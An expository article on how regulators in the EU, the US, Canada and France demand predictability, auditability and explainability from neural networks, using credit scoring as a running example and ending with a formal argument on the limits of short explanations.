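# Predictability and Explainability as Regulatory Demands on Neural Networks

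## What it means for a learned model to be predictable, auditable and explainable

A learned model, such as a neural network, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) fitted to data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers use or want to use such models for decisions that the law regulates. Regulators commonly ask that the models behave predictably, that they leave evidence outsiders can check (auditability), and that somebody can give reasons for what they do (explainability). A system can have one of these properties and lack another, though critics often treat them as one when they complain that a neural network is a "black box".

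When a bank's neural network refuses an applicant, the applicant wants to know why, whether the bank had the facts right, and what would have to change for the next application to succeed. The public authority that supervises the bank wants evidence that refusals across many thousands of applicants follow the risk of default, and that what the bank says about its model is true. The bank wants to know how the model will behave if a recession next year brings in applications unlike any in its records. Statutes and supervisory rules turn some of these demands into duties, which vary by country and sector.

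### A function fitted to data

The lender's network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x describing the applicant (income, debts, years at the present address) and returns a number y, here an estimated probability of default. The lender refuses the application when y exceeds a threshold, say 0.08. Nobody knows the true relation between applicants and defaults. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) describes supervised learning as approximating such an unknown function from N examples, each of which pairs an input with its known output. For the lender, these examples are past borrowers and whether they repaid. The training program starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the known answers for a small batch of borrowers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error,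 and repeats this many times.

Even a small network of this kind, with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, holds 12,301 numbers. Each unit in the two layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. The bank can print every number and follow every multiplication, but it cannot say what weight 7,406 is for because, as Ciatto and colleagues explain, a single number in this type of network means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. They contrast this with the decision tree, a learned model that sorts applicants by a sequence of questions and that a person can draw on paper. So learning from data does not by itself make a model opaque, though even a tree becomes hard to follow as the problem grows.

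Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adopts computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between a system that its owner keeps secret and a system too complex for any human to comprehend. Disclosure removes secrecy but does not make a complex system easier to comprehend. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people may not know which elements of a learned program came from human choices, which follow logically from those choices, and which came from the data. That claim is too strong for the lender's network, because its developers know which code they wrote and that training set the weights, though they do not know what rule, if any, a given group of weights implements.

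### Three senses of predictability

Predictability covers three properties that have different tests.

Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. A network with fixed weights is repeatable in principle, since it only does arithmetic. In practice, large language models usually generate each word partly at random, and a bank that retrains its model in April may refuse an application it would have approved in March.

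Bounded behaviour means that the output stays within stated limits for every input of a stated kind, so that f(x) lies in a set B for every x in a set S. For example, a lender might want to be sure that no applicant whose debts exceed three years' income receives a default estimate below 5%. Such a bound is hard to establish because it must hold for every input in S. A million trials without a violation do not prove it unless they cover all of S.

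A model is predictable if a person can say in advance what it will do with a given input. Anyone with a copy of a model that always gives the same output for the same input can do this in a limited sense, by running the copy first. This works for an application already received, but it doesn't help with future applicants whose details are unknown, or with a question about a group described in words, such as how the model will treat people who have just arrived from abroad.

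Repeatability, bounded behaviour and foresight do not guarantee one another. A model that adds a random amount of up to one point to each credit score is bounded but not repeatable. A network that flips from refusal to approval when income rises by ten euros will surprise its users even though it is repeatable. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) rightly lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems, but it blurs the difference between repeatability and the other two properties when it contrasts neural networks with "deterministic software". A network with fixed weights is also deterministic. The report warns that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output and that no theory guarantees the behaviour, which are problems of bounds and foresight. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a work on language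 models in military decisions, also describes a lack of foresight. Its "predictability problem" is that people find it hard to anticipate what these systems will do even when they function as designed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A network that wrongly refuses every self-employed loan applicant is unreliable, but its failures are easy to foresee. A network that errs once in a thousand cases may be reliable enough even though nobody can tell which case it will get wrong next. The ICRC also divides predictability into knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. Knowing the process is closer to what most other writers mean by explainability,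 which is one reason debates on the subject make little progress. The ICRC's practical advice is easier to apply in other fields. It recommends limiting a system's task, setting, duration and area of use to make the consequences more predictable. A lender can follow this advice by letting the network decide only small loans to salaried applicants and sending the rest to staff.

### Reasons for the applicant, evidence for the inspector

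Explainability means that someone can give a person a true and understandable account of either one decision or the whole model. An account of one decision might tell a loan applicant that debts take up 48% of income and that the network would have approved the loan at 35%. An account of the whole model describes how it treats applicants in general, for instance that debts count for more when the credit history is short. Each decision can be worked out from a full and exact account of the whole model, but even a thousand true accounts of individual decisions do not establish how the network will treat the next applicant.

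The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes "shades of black-boxiness", which depend on the recipient's background knowledge and mental capacity as well as on the system. The applicant has one case and probably no statistics, and needs something to correct, act on or contest. An inspector is anyone who checks a system from outside its maker, such as a public authority, a certifier or a hired auditor. Inspectors can cope with a long technical explanation and need it to be exact, since a slight error may hide the fault they are looking for. This exactness is called fidelity, which is how closely an explanation agrees with what the model computes. There is a trade-off between fidelity and brevity, because a short explanation of a complex model cannot be right everywhere.

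Auditability means that an outsider can check claims about the system against evidence, so the claims must be specific enough to be proved false and the evidence must be available. "Our model is fair" is too vague to check, but an inspector can use loan records to check the claim that "fewer than 3% of the borrowers approved in 2023 defaulted within two years." To check that a particular version of the model refused a particular application, the inspector needs a log and a stored copy of the weights. Neither check requires anyone to understand how the network arrives at its estimates. Conversely, if a bank sends its applicants fluent reasons that nobody outside can compare with the model, the applicants cannot tell whether those reasons are true.

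### Systems that have one property without another

Suppose the lender drops the network, asks twenty yes-or-no questions and stores a verdict for each possible set of answers. The table has 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million. It is repeatable, anyone can look up a verdict in advance, and an inspector's computer can go through every row and confirm whatever bound the bank has promised. But the table holds no reasons. Asked why it refused, the bank can only point to the row. A patient clerk could compare that row with the twenty rows that differ from it in a single answer, and might find that a different answer to question seven would have brought approval. The applicant could use that. It still would not tell anyone why the two verdicts differ. (The exhaustive check does not last, either: with sixty questions the table would have more than a billion billion rows.)

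A three-line program can be fully explainable even though its outcome is unpredictable. It counts the loan applicants, uses a physical source of randomness to draw a number from 1 to that count, and grants one loan to the applicant with that number. Anyone can read the whole program, and the explanation to the rejected applicants is short, exact and complete. Yet nobody can predict who will get the loan, and a second run will probably pick someone else. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) gives the general reason, which is that prediction requires both understanding and the values of the variables that determine the outcome. Here the missing value is the random number. It is still predictable that the program will grant exactly one loan and that each of n applicants has a 1/n chance of getting it. To audit last Tuesday's draw, an inspector needs a trustworthy record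 of it, because the code shows only what should have happened.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. Drug regulators can approve a medicine on the strength of trials while its mechanism is still in doubt. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London used such cases to argue against requiring all medical AI to be explainable. He accepts that explanations deserve trust in structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate how a bridge will bear a load. Medicine mostly lacks such knowledge, and acting on mistaken theories has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical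 trials to show that this was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, despite the theory supporting them. In London's view, a measured result deserves more confidence than a theory about its cause, and a hospital that chooses a simple model over a more accurate opaque one exposes its patients to avoidable errors.

London makes this argument on the condition that regulators confine each model to the specific tasks it has been validated for, and that models are tested on several data sets, compared with standard care in trials before deployment, and checked again as clinical practice changes. In effect, this gives up explainability in return for auditability and the ability to predict rates of benefit, since a trial can show how many patients in a hundred will benefit but seldom which ones.

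The comparison holds only partly for lenders. Researchers in a trial can follow the patients in both arms, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can therefore validate its approvals far better than its refusals, which are the decisions people contest. An applicant may also be entitled to reasons, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide. Even in medicine, whether AI must be explainable is still an open question. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not an equally compelling one against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

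### The UNIDIR study

Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have needed the same distinction. In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of predictability and understandability in military AI. Both terms were already central to the talks, but according to the announcement in UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), it remained unclear what either meant for an intelligent system. According to a UNIDIR catalogue entry (2021), AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which draws on Holland Michel's study, treats predictability as the answer to the question "what will the system do?" and adds that a failure can also be predictable. Understandability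 concerns why the system behaves as it does.

According to the summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable. How well operators can understand and anticipate a system depends on their own capacities and on the environment. The lender's network may rarely surprise an analyst who has watched it through two calm years, but often surprise a new colleague in a recession. The study nonetheless calls for standardised metrics for both qualities, though any such metric would have to specify the user and the setting to be informative. The study also holds that understanding matters after the event, when investigators need to know why a system acted as it did and whether the people responsible could reasonably have anticipated the effects.

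Researchers disagree about how much a user needs to understand a system before using it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that reliable prediction can be enough. A soldier who has learned when a weapon works and when it does not can use it responsibly without knowing why, much as soldiers work with animals. On this account, explanations mainly serve designers and the people who trace faults. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that an opaque system always remains partly unpredictable to the human, so nobody can use it with complete confidence. Even aspirin would not meet that standard, but the objection has some force. Experience teaches a user how a system behaves in familiar conditions, and some understanding of the mechanism would help the user predict its behavior in new ones. Wood's argument also depends on training and repeated use, whereas a loan applicant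 encounters the network only once. An inspector's work is closer to tracing faults than to operating a weapon, so inspectors would probably need explanations even on Wood's account.

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether test results are a sufficient basis for "explaining" what an AI-enabled attack system does. If predictability and explainability are distinct, test results are not sufficient, because good results justify expecting similar results in future but don't give reasons for what the system does. Whether the law should accept test results in place of reasons is a separate question.

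Developers and regulators have six ways to meet the three demands. A developer can choose an interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, which a person can read directly. Post-hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate procedure to explain each decision afterwards. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the network's internal parts compute. Testers run the model on chosen inputs and infer how it will behave on others. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Outside inspectors can check the developer's claims with black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also shows the weights and internal activity.

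## What the laws and supervisors demand

Neither the European Union nor the United States has one law that covers predictability, auditability and explainability together. The duties are spread across several texts, some of them older than the use of neural networks in lending. Some of these duties protect the applicant, and others help the people who run or check the model. A bank in Vienna that uses a neural network to automatically refuse a consumer loan in December 2026 must explain the refusal to the applicant, and a year later it will also need a system that keeps logs and performs consistently. A bank in Chicago must give the applicant its principal reasons for a refusal, but the federal guidance on testing the model is not enforceable.

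### Logs, instructions and consistency under the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and screening job applications. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, can also count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, and a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring network is both.

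These duties do not yet bind anyone. Under the original Act, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, notes that duties already in force stayed in force.

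Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies the log's contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use and the people who verified the match. It leaves the contents open for a credit model. To reconstruct a refusal, an inspector needs the input data, the version of the model and the threshold that applied on the day, so a time and a score would hardly be enough. The general minimum for keeping logs is six months, though banks must keep theirs as part of their records under financial services law.

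Article 13, titled "transparency", requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps to explain its output, and this qualifier allows for a system that has no such capacity. An inspector can check the instructions against test results fairly easily, but would need a trial with loan officers to find out whether they can interpret the score after reading the instructions.

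Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This requires some explainability and predictability, since a loan officer who cannot tell when the network is likely to be wrong has no basis for overruling it. A record of how often staff overruled the network and how those loans turned out would be better evidence of effective oversight than an override button, although the Act does not require such a record.

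Article 15 comes closest to a demand for predictability. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. This consistency concerns levels of performance, so a bank could retrain its network, reverse its decisions on hundreds of identical applications and still comply if the error rate held steady. Providers must make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but the article doesn't require them to guarantee bounded behaviour for every input. They must declare accuracy figures in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum for credit scoring or any other use. Test results and continued monitoring could show compliance even if nobody could predict what the system would do with a particular applicant.

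The provider must also write technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV, point 2(b), requires this documentation to describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. For the lender's network, the provider could truthfully write that two layers of 100 units estimate the probability of default and that training reduced the error on past loans. That would describe how the developers made the model but not how it treats the self-employed. The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. It could mean the inputs, in which case the provider can report which ones matter most on average, or the weights, in which case no one can state the relevance of each. The drafters probably meant something closer to the inputs, but two honest providers could still file very different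 documents.

### The applicant's right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives rights to people affected by automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a company is allowed to make such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disputed whether those words created a right to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a general description of the system.

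In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), a person whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. Had that argument succeeded, the lender would have owed her an explanation it did not have, and SCHUFA, which did have it, would have owed her nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

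The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned what the agency then has to tell the person. A mobile telephone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court and pleaded trade secrecy, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how the score had come about.

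The judgment became final, but CK received nothing more, because the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. The expert concluded that it owed her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert said, the agency should also hand over the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed a very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

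On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result it gave for her. However complex the processing, the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise or intelligible enough. The CJEU added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why it had reported a good rating to her but supplied a bad one to the operator.

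The CJEU required an explanation rather than the audit that the expert had in effect designed. With the formula, her own values and the comparison list, CK could have recomputed her score and tested whether the agency applied the same rule to others. With a concise explanation she can understand the refusal and contest it, but she has to take its accuracy largely on trust. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for her to verify it. The CJEU did not go that far, so an applicant usually cannot check alone whether an explanation describes what was "actually applied". The CJEU assigned part of the checking to supervisory authorities and courts. A company that claims trade secrecy, or the privacy of third parties, must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU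 rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because it settled in advance what an authority or judge must decide case by case.

Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) has given borrowers further rights. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it covers loans on which a member of staff made the final decision. The GDPR may not cover these, because it refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The consumer may ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and may give their point of view and request a review by a person. A bank could show compliance with its letters to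 applicants and records of its reviews. These would prove that it gave explanations and carried out reviews, but it is harder to establish whether the explanations matched the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends a similar right beyond credit. A person adversely affected by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right even if a recruiter made the final decision. The deployer might answer that the system ranked the candidate 40th of 200 and that the recruiter interviewed only the first 20. That answer would explain the procedure but not why the candidate ranked 40th. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a refused borrower will normally rely on the GDPR or the Directive. Article 86 is outside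 the chapter on high-risk duties, but it depends on the Act's list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a creditor to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the creditor refuses credit, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

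The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

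The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. In both, the creditor subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from an average for that factor and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant has 20 points for debts and 12 for length of residence. If applicants at or just above the pass mark average 34 and 18, the shortfalls are 14 and 6, and debts come first. If all applicants average 28 and 21, the shortfalls are 8 and 9, and length of residence comes first. Two creditors with the same scorecard and the same applicant could therefore lawfully give their reasons in a different order.

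Both methods require a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. In the lender's network, the effect of debts depends on income, credit history and every other input, so there is no separate debt score to compare with an average. The commentary also allows any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. But a lender with a network can't apply the two methods to get results for comparison, so it must choose a procedure and defend it.

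The CFPB once addressed this difficulty directly, telling creditors in Circular 2022-03 that they may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned that using the checklist in the regulation's sample forms satisfies the duty only if the reasons ticked are specific and are the principal ones. According to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*, the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal removed the agency's statement that the law rules out some models altogether, but the statute, the regulation and the commentary quoted above remain, so a lender that ticks a convenient but untrue reason still breaks the law.

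The one report of a replacement is an opinion column in the mortgage trade press, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026). It describes a Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, that closely resembles the withdrawn circular of 2022. Given the source and that resemblance, a lender would be unwise to rely on the report without the Bureau's own text.

### Model-risk rules for banks and insurers

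Bank supervisors worry more about the bank's losses if its model is wrong than about the refused applicant. For fifteen years American examiners worked from SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on "model risk". On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. It covers the lender's network but not generative AI or AI agents, so the bank would have to work out its own controls if it also used a language model to read loan files.

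Under SR 26-2, reviewers validate a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. They should have the expertise and independence to challenge the developers, and enough standing in the bank to force a change. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that examining the theory behind a model's design may be impractical in some cases, and that measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models may serve instead. London similarly argues that in medicine a measured result can count for more than a theory of its cause. A bank can follow all of this guidance and forecast next year's default rate without being able to explain why it refused any particular applicant.

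Canada's rules apply more widely and cover explainability at greater length. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks, insurers and trust companies, issued *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to every federally regulated institution in proportion to its size and risk, and it covers all kinds of AI models. Each institution must set its own requirements for explainability, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then assesses whether the model's outputs are explainable enough for their intended use. If a model is a black box, the institution should consider alternative controls. OSFI states in its *Backgrounder* that the guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach.

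The Canadian guideline is more specific about record-keeping than about explainability. For every model that carries more than negligible risk, the institution must keep an inventory entry listing the version, deployment date, data sources, approved uses, known limitations, and names of the reviewer and approver. An inspector can check each of these items. The guideline has no comparable test for "appropriately explainable". Each institution defines that requirement for itself, so an inspector can mainly check whether it followed its own policy, and a lender could comply fully by setting a modest requirement and meeting it.

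### The ACPR's four levels of explanation

Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) had earlier proposed four levels for how deep an explanation should go, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document for the French supervisor of banks and insurers, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR). They based the levels partly on workshops with financial firms whose models and code the ACPR's staff had examined.

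Level 1, observation, covers what the algorithm is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, and an information sheet can be enough. Level 2, justification, is a simplified explanation of why the algorithm produced a given result. At level 3, approximation, analysts apply explanatory methods to the model and study its structure to work out roughly how it operates. Level 4, replication, is about proving that the algorithm works correctly, which requires a line-by-line review of the source code, an analysis of all the data and an examination of the model and its parameters.

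The appropriate level depends on the recipient and the risk, so one model may need explanations at several levels. For an online home insurance quote, Dupont and colleagues suggest level 2 for the customer and level 3 for the internal auditor. An analyst who reviews alerts about assets that may have to be frozen needs only level 1, provided the algorithm does not change how the analyst works. Their only example of level 4 is for the team that validates a model of an institution's solvency margins. The board that approves the same model gets level 2.

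Replication, the top level of the scale, is closer to auditability than to explanation. A validation team that can reproduce every output has excellent evidence of what the model computes, but may still be unable to tell a customer why a premium is high. The formula that the CJEU rejected as an explanation for CK is the sort of material that level 4 requires. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that a single measure of depth oversimplifies. They are also optimistic about what replication proves. Reproducing a neural network's output from its code and weights shows that the record is complete, but not that the estimates are right for the next applicant.

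The French document is more exact about repeatability than any of the statutes. Retraining a model can change its decisions, so a bank may be unable to reproduce an old decision when a customer exercises a GDPR right. Dupont and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions archive every model version used in production.

### Writing a rule that an inspector can check

Phrases such as "clear and comprehensible" and "appropriately explainable" give an inspector little to measure. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in writing a better policy on explanations. Researchers with backgrounds in AI and in policy spent ten weeks drafting it. Each week they revised the draft, tried to comply with it or get round it, and judged together how well it had worked. They found that they had to discuss what would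 count as evidence of compliance while still writing the policy, and that studies with human subjects were an important form of such evidence.

If a rule says only that loan explanations "shall be understandable", for example, a bank can simply declare that its explanations are. If the rule instead requires that 16 of 20 refused applicants can name the main reason after reading the letter, an inspector can repeat the test. A bank might still evade the rule by recruiting its own staff as readers, so regulators would have to specify who the readers must be. Even then, the test would measure only understanding, and all 20 applicants might correctly repeat a reason that had nothing to do with the network's output. To catch that, the rule would also need a test of the explanation's fidelity to the network.

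Nahar and colleagues were optimistic in their conclusion, but they were writing for themselves, with no company's money at stake. Later experiments gave policies to people who had not drafted them. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), 124 students had to explain an opaque device that grades diabetic eye disease from smartphone images. Each student received one of six policies at random. Some policies contained a paragraph of general requirements, others added a list of eight specific ones, and only some stated a purpose, such as preserving the dignity of individuals. The length of the policy affected how students dealt with some of the requirements, but stating a purpose made no difference, and the explanations were generally poor. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), a larger experiment, also found that developers struggled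 to design explanations that were meaningful to end users. Students may not respond to a policy as a bank's compliance department would, but the results suggest that a more detailed duty to explain will not alone produce good explanations, and that supervisors who want them will have to test them on readers.

### Does a demand for explanations amount to a ban?

Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, argued in *How Should We Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that a demand for explanation is much harder to meet before a system is used than after it causes harm. After an accident or a wrongful refusal, experts can often analyse what the system did, and that is usually enough to decide who should compensate the victim. But if a regulator requires makers to explain how a system will reach its decisions before it goes on the market, makers of neural networks cannot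 comply, so the rule amounts to a ban. Reed would require explanations in advance only for systems that threaten fundamental rights, or where the public needs reassurance before it will accept the technology.

None of the texts now in force or forthcoming imposes the requirement that the warning describes. Annex IV comes closest, because the provider must write the documentation before selling the system. But a provider can describe a network's "general logic" by its design, training and most important inputs, without setting out how it will treat each kind of applicant. OSFI expressly leaves every modelling approach open. The GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and Regulation B all require explanations after the decision, the timing Reed prefers.

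However, the distinction between explaining before and after use is less firm than Reed's argument requires. A bank that must explain every refusal on request has to know before it uses a network that it will be able to do so. The duty to explain afterwards is therefore in effect a condition of use, as the CFPB concluded in its 2022 circular. Whether this condition excludes neural networks depends on how much the explanation must contain. In the United States the lender must name the principal factors, a modest requirement that many explanation methods are said to meet. In the European Union it must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, and if courts read "actually" strictly, some networks may fail. Reed's own exception also applies to many of these cases, because the EU legislature listed credit scoring as high-risk out of concern for fundamental rights. His argument is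 therefore a good reason not to require a full narrative before approval, but it does little to justify dropping existing duties.

### The demands side by side

The table shows who can rely on each text and what evidence an inspector could ask to see. The evidence column goes beyond the wording of the texts in places, because several of them impose a duty without specifying how to prove compliance. Medical devices and aircraft also have their own rules.

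| Text | Property demanded | For whom | Evidence that would show compliance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Auditability | Providers, deployers, authorities | Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Explainability of outputs | Deployers | Instructions that agree with test results; trials with users | Same dates |
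| AI Act, Article 14 | Explainability and some foreseeability | Staff who oversee the system | Working controls; records of overrides and their results | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Predictability of performance levels | Deployers and affected people | Declared accuracy figures, tests, monitoring | Same dates |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | Auditability; a general account of the model | Authorities | Technical documentation of design, aims and parameters | Same dates |
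| AI Act, Article 86 | Explainability of the system's role in a decision | Affected people | The deployer's answer, checked against its procedure | Little effect likely before 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Explainability, with fidelity to what the company actually did | Affected people | A concise explanation; protected details for the authority or court | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Explainability and human review | Borrowers | Explanation letters and review records | Applicable since 20 November 2026 |
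| ECOA and Regulation B | Explainability, limited to the principal reasons | Credit applicants | Notices that match the factors actually scored | In force; both CFPB circulars on the subject withdrawn |
| SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve and others) | Predictability of performance; internal auditability | Banks and their examiners | Validation reports, comparison with outcomes, monitoring | Replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026; not enforceable |
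| Guideline E-23 (OSFI) | Auditability; explainability to a standard the institution sets | Institutions and their supervisor | Model inventory and independent reviews | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |
| ACPR levels (Dupont and colleagues) | Explainability at levels 1 to 3, auditability at level 4 | Customers, internal control, auditors | From an information sheet up to full replication | Discussion document of 2020; not binding |

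## Why a short explanation of a complex model cannot be exact

Several of these laws call for explanations that are both easy to follow and true to the model. The CJEU, for example, wanted a concise account of the procedure "actually applied" to CK. Computer scientists had suspected for some time that the two demands conflict. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) observed, without a proof, that a complete trace of a deep network's prediction would be far too complex to understand, but that "any simplification sacrifices faithfulness". In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) formalized the idea and concluded that some explainability rules demand the impossible. Rao's central theorem is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion.

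### Measuring complexity and error

Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g meant to give the same outputs. For the lender's network, g might be the rule "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income".

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function g on a fixed general-purpose computer. Choosing a different computer changes K by at most a constant number of bits that does not depend on the function. K depends on what a network computes, not on its size. If a network with 12,301 weights applied the 40% rule to every applicant, its K would be as low as the rule's, and a one-line explanation would be exact. Weld and Bansal overlook this case in their remark.

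For any length k, Rao defines the explanation error as the smallest error that a program of at most k bits can achieve:

ε(k) = the minimum of E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

E(f, g) is the disagreement between the model and the explanation, either on average over the inputs that occur or in the worst case over all possible inputs. A larger k never increases the minimum error, which reaches zero no later than k = K(f) because a program of that length can compute the model itself.

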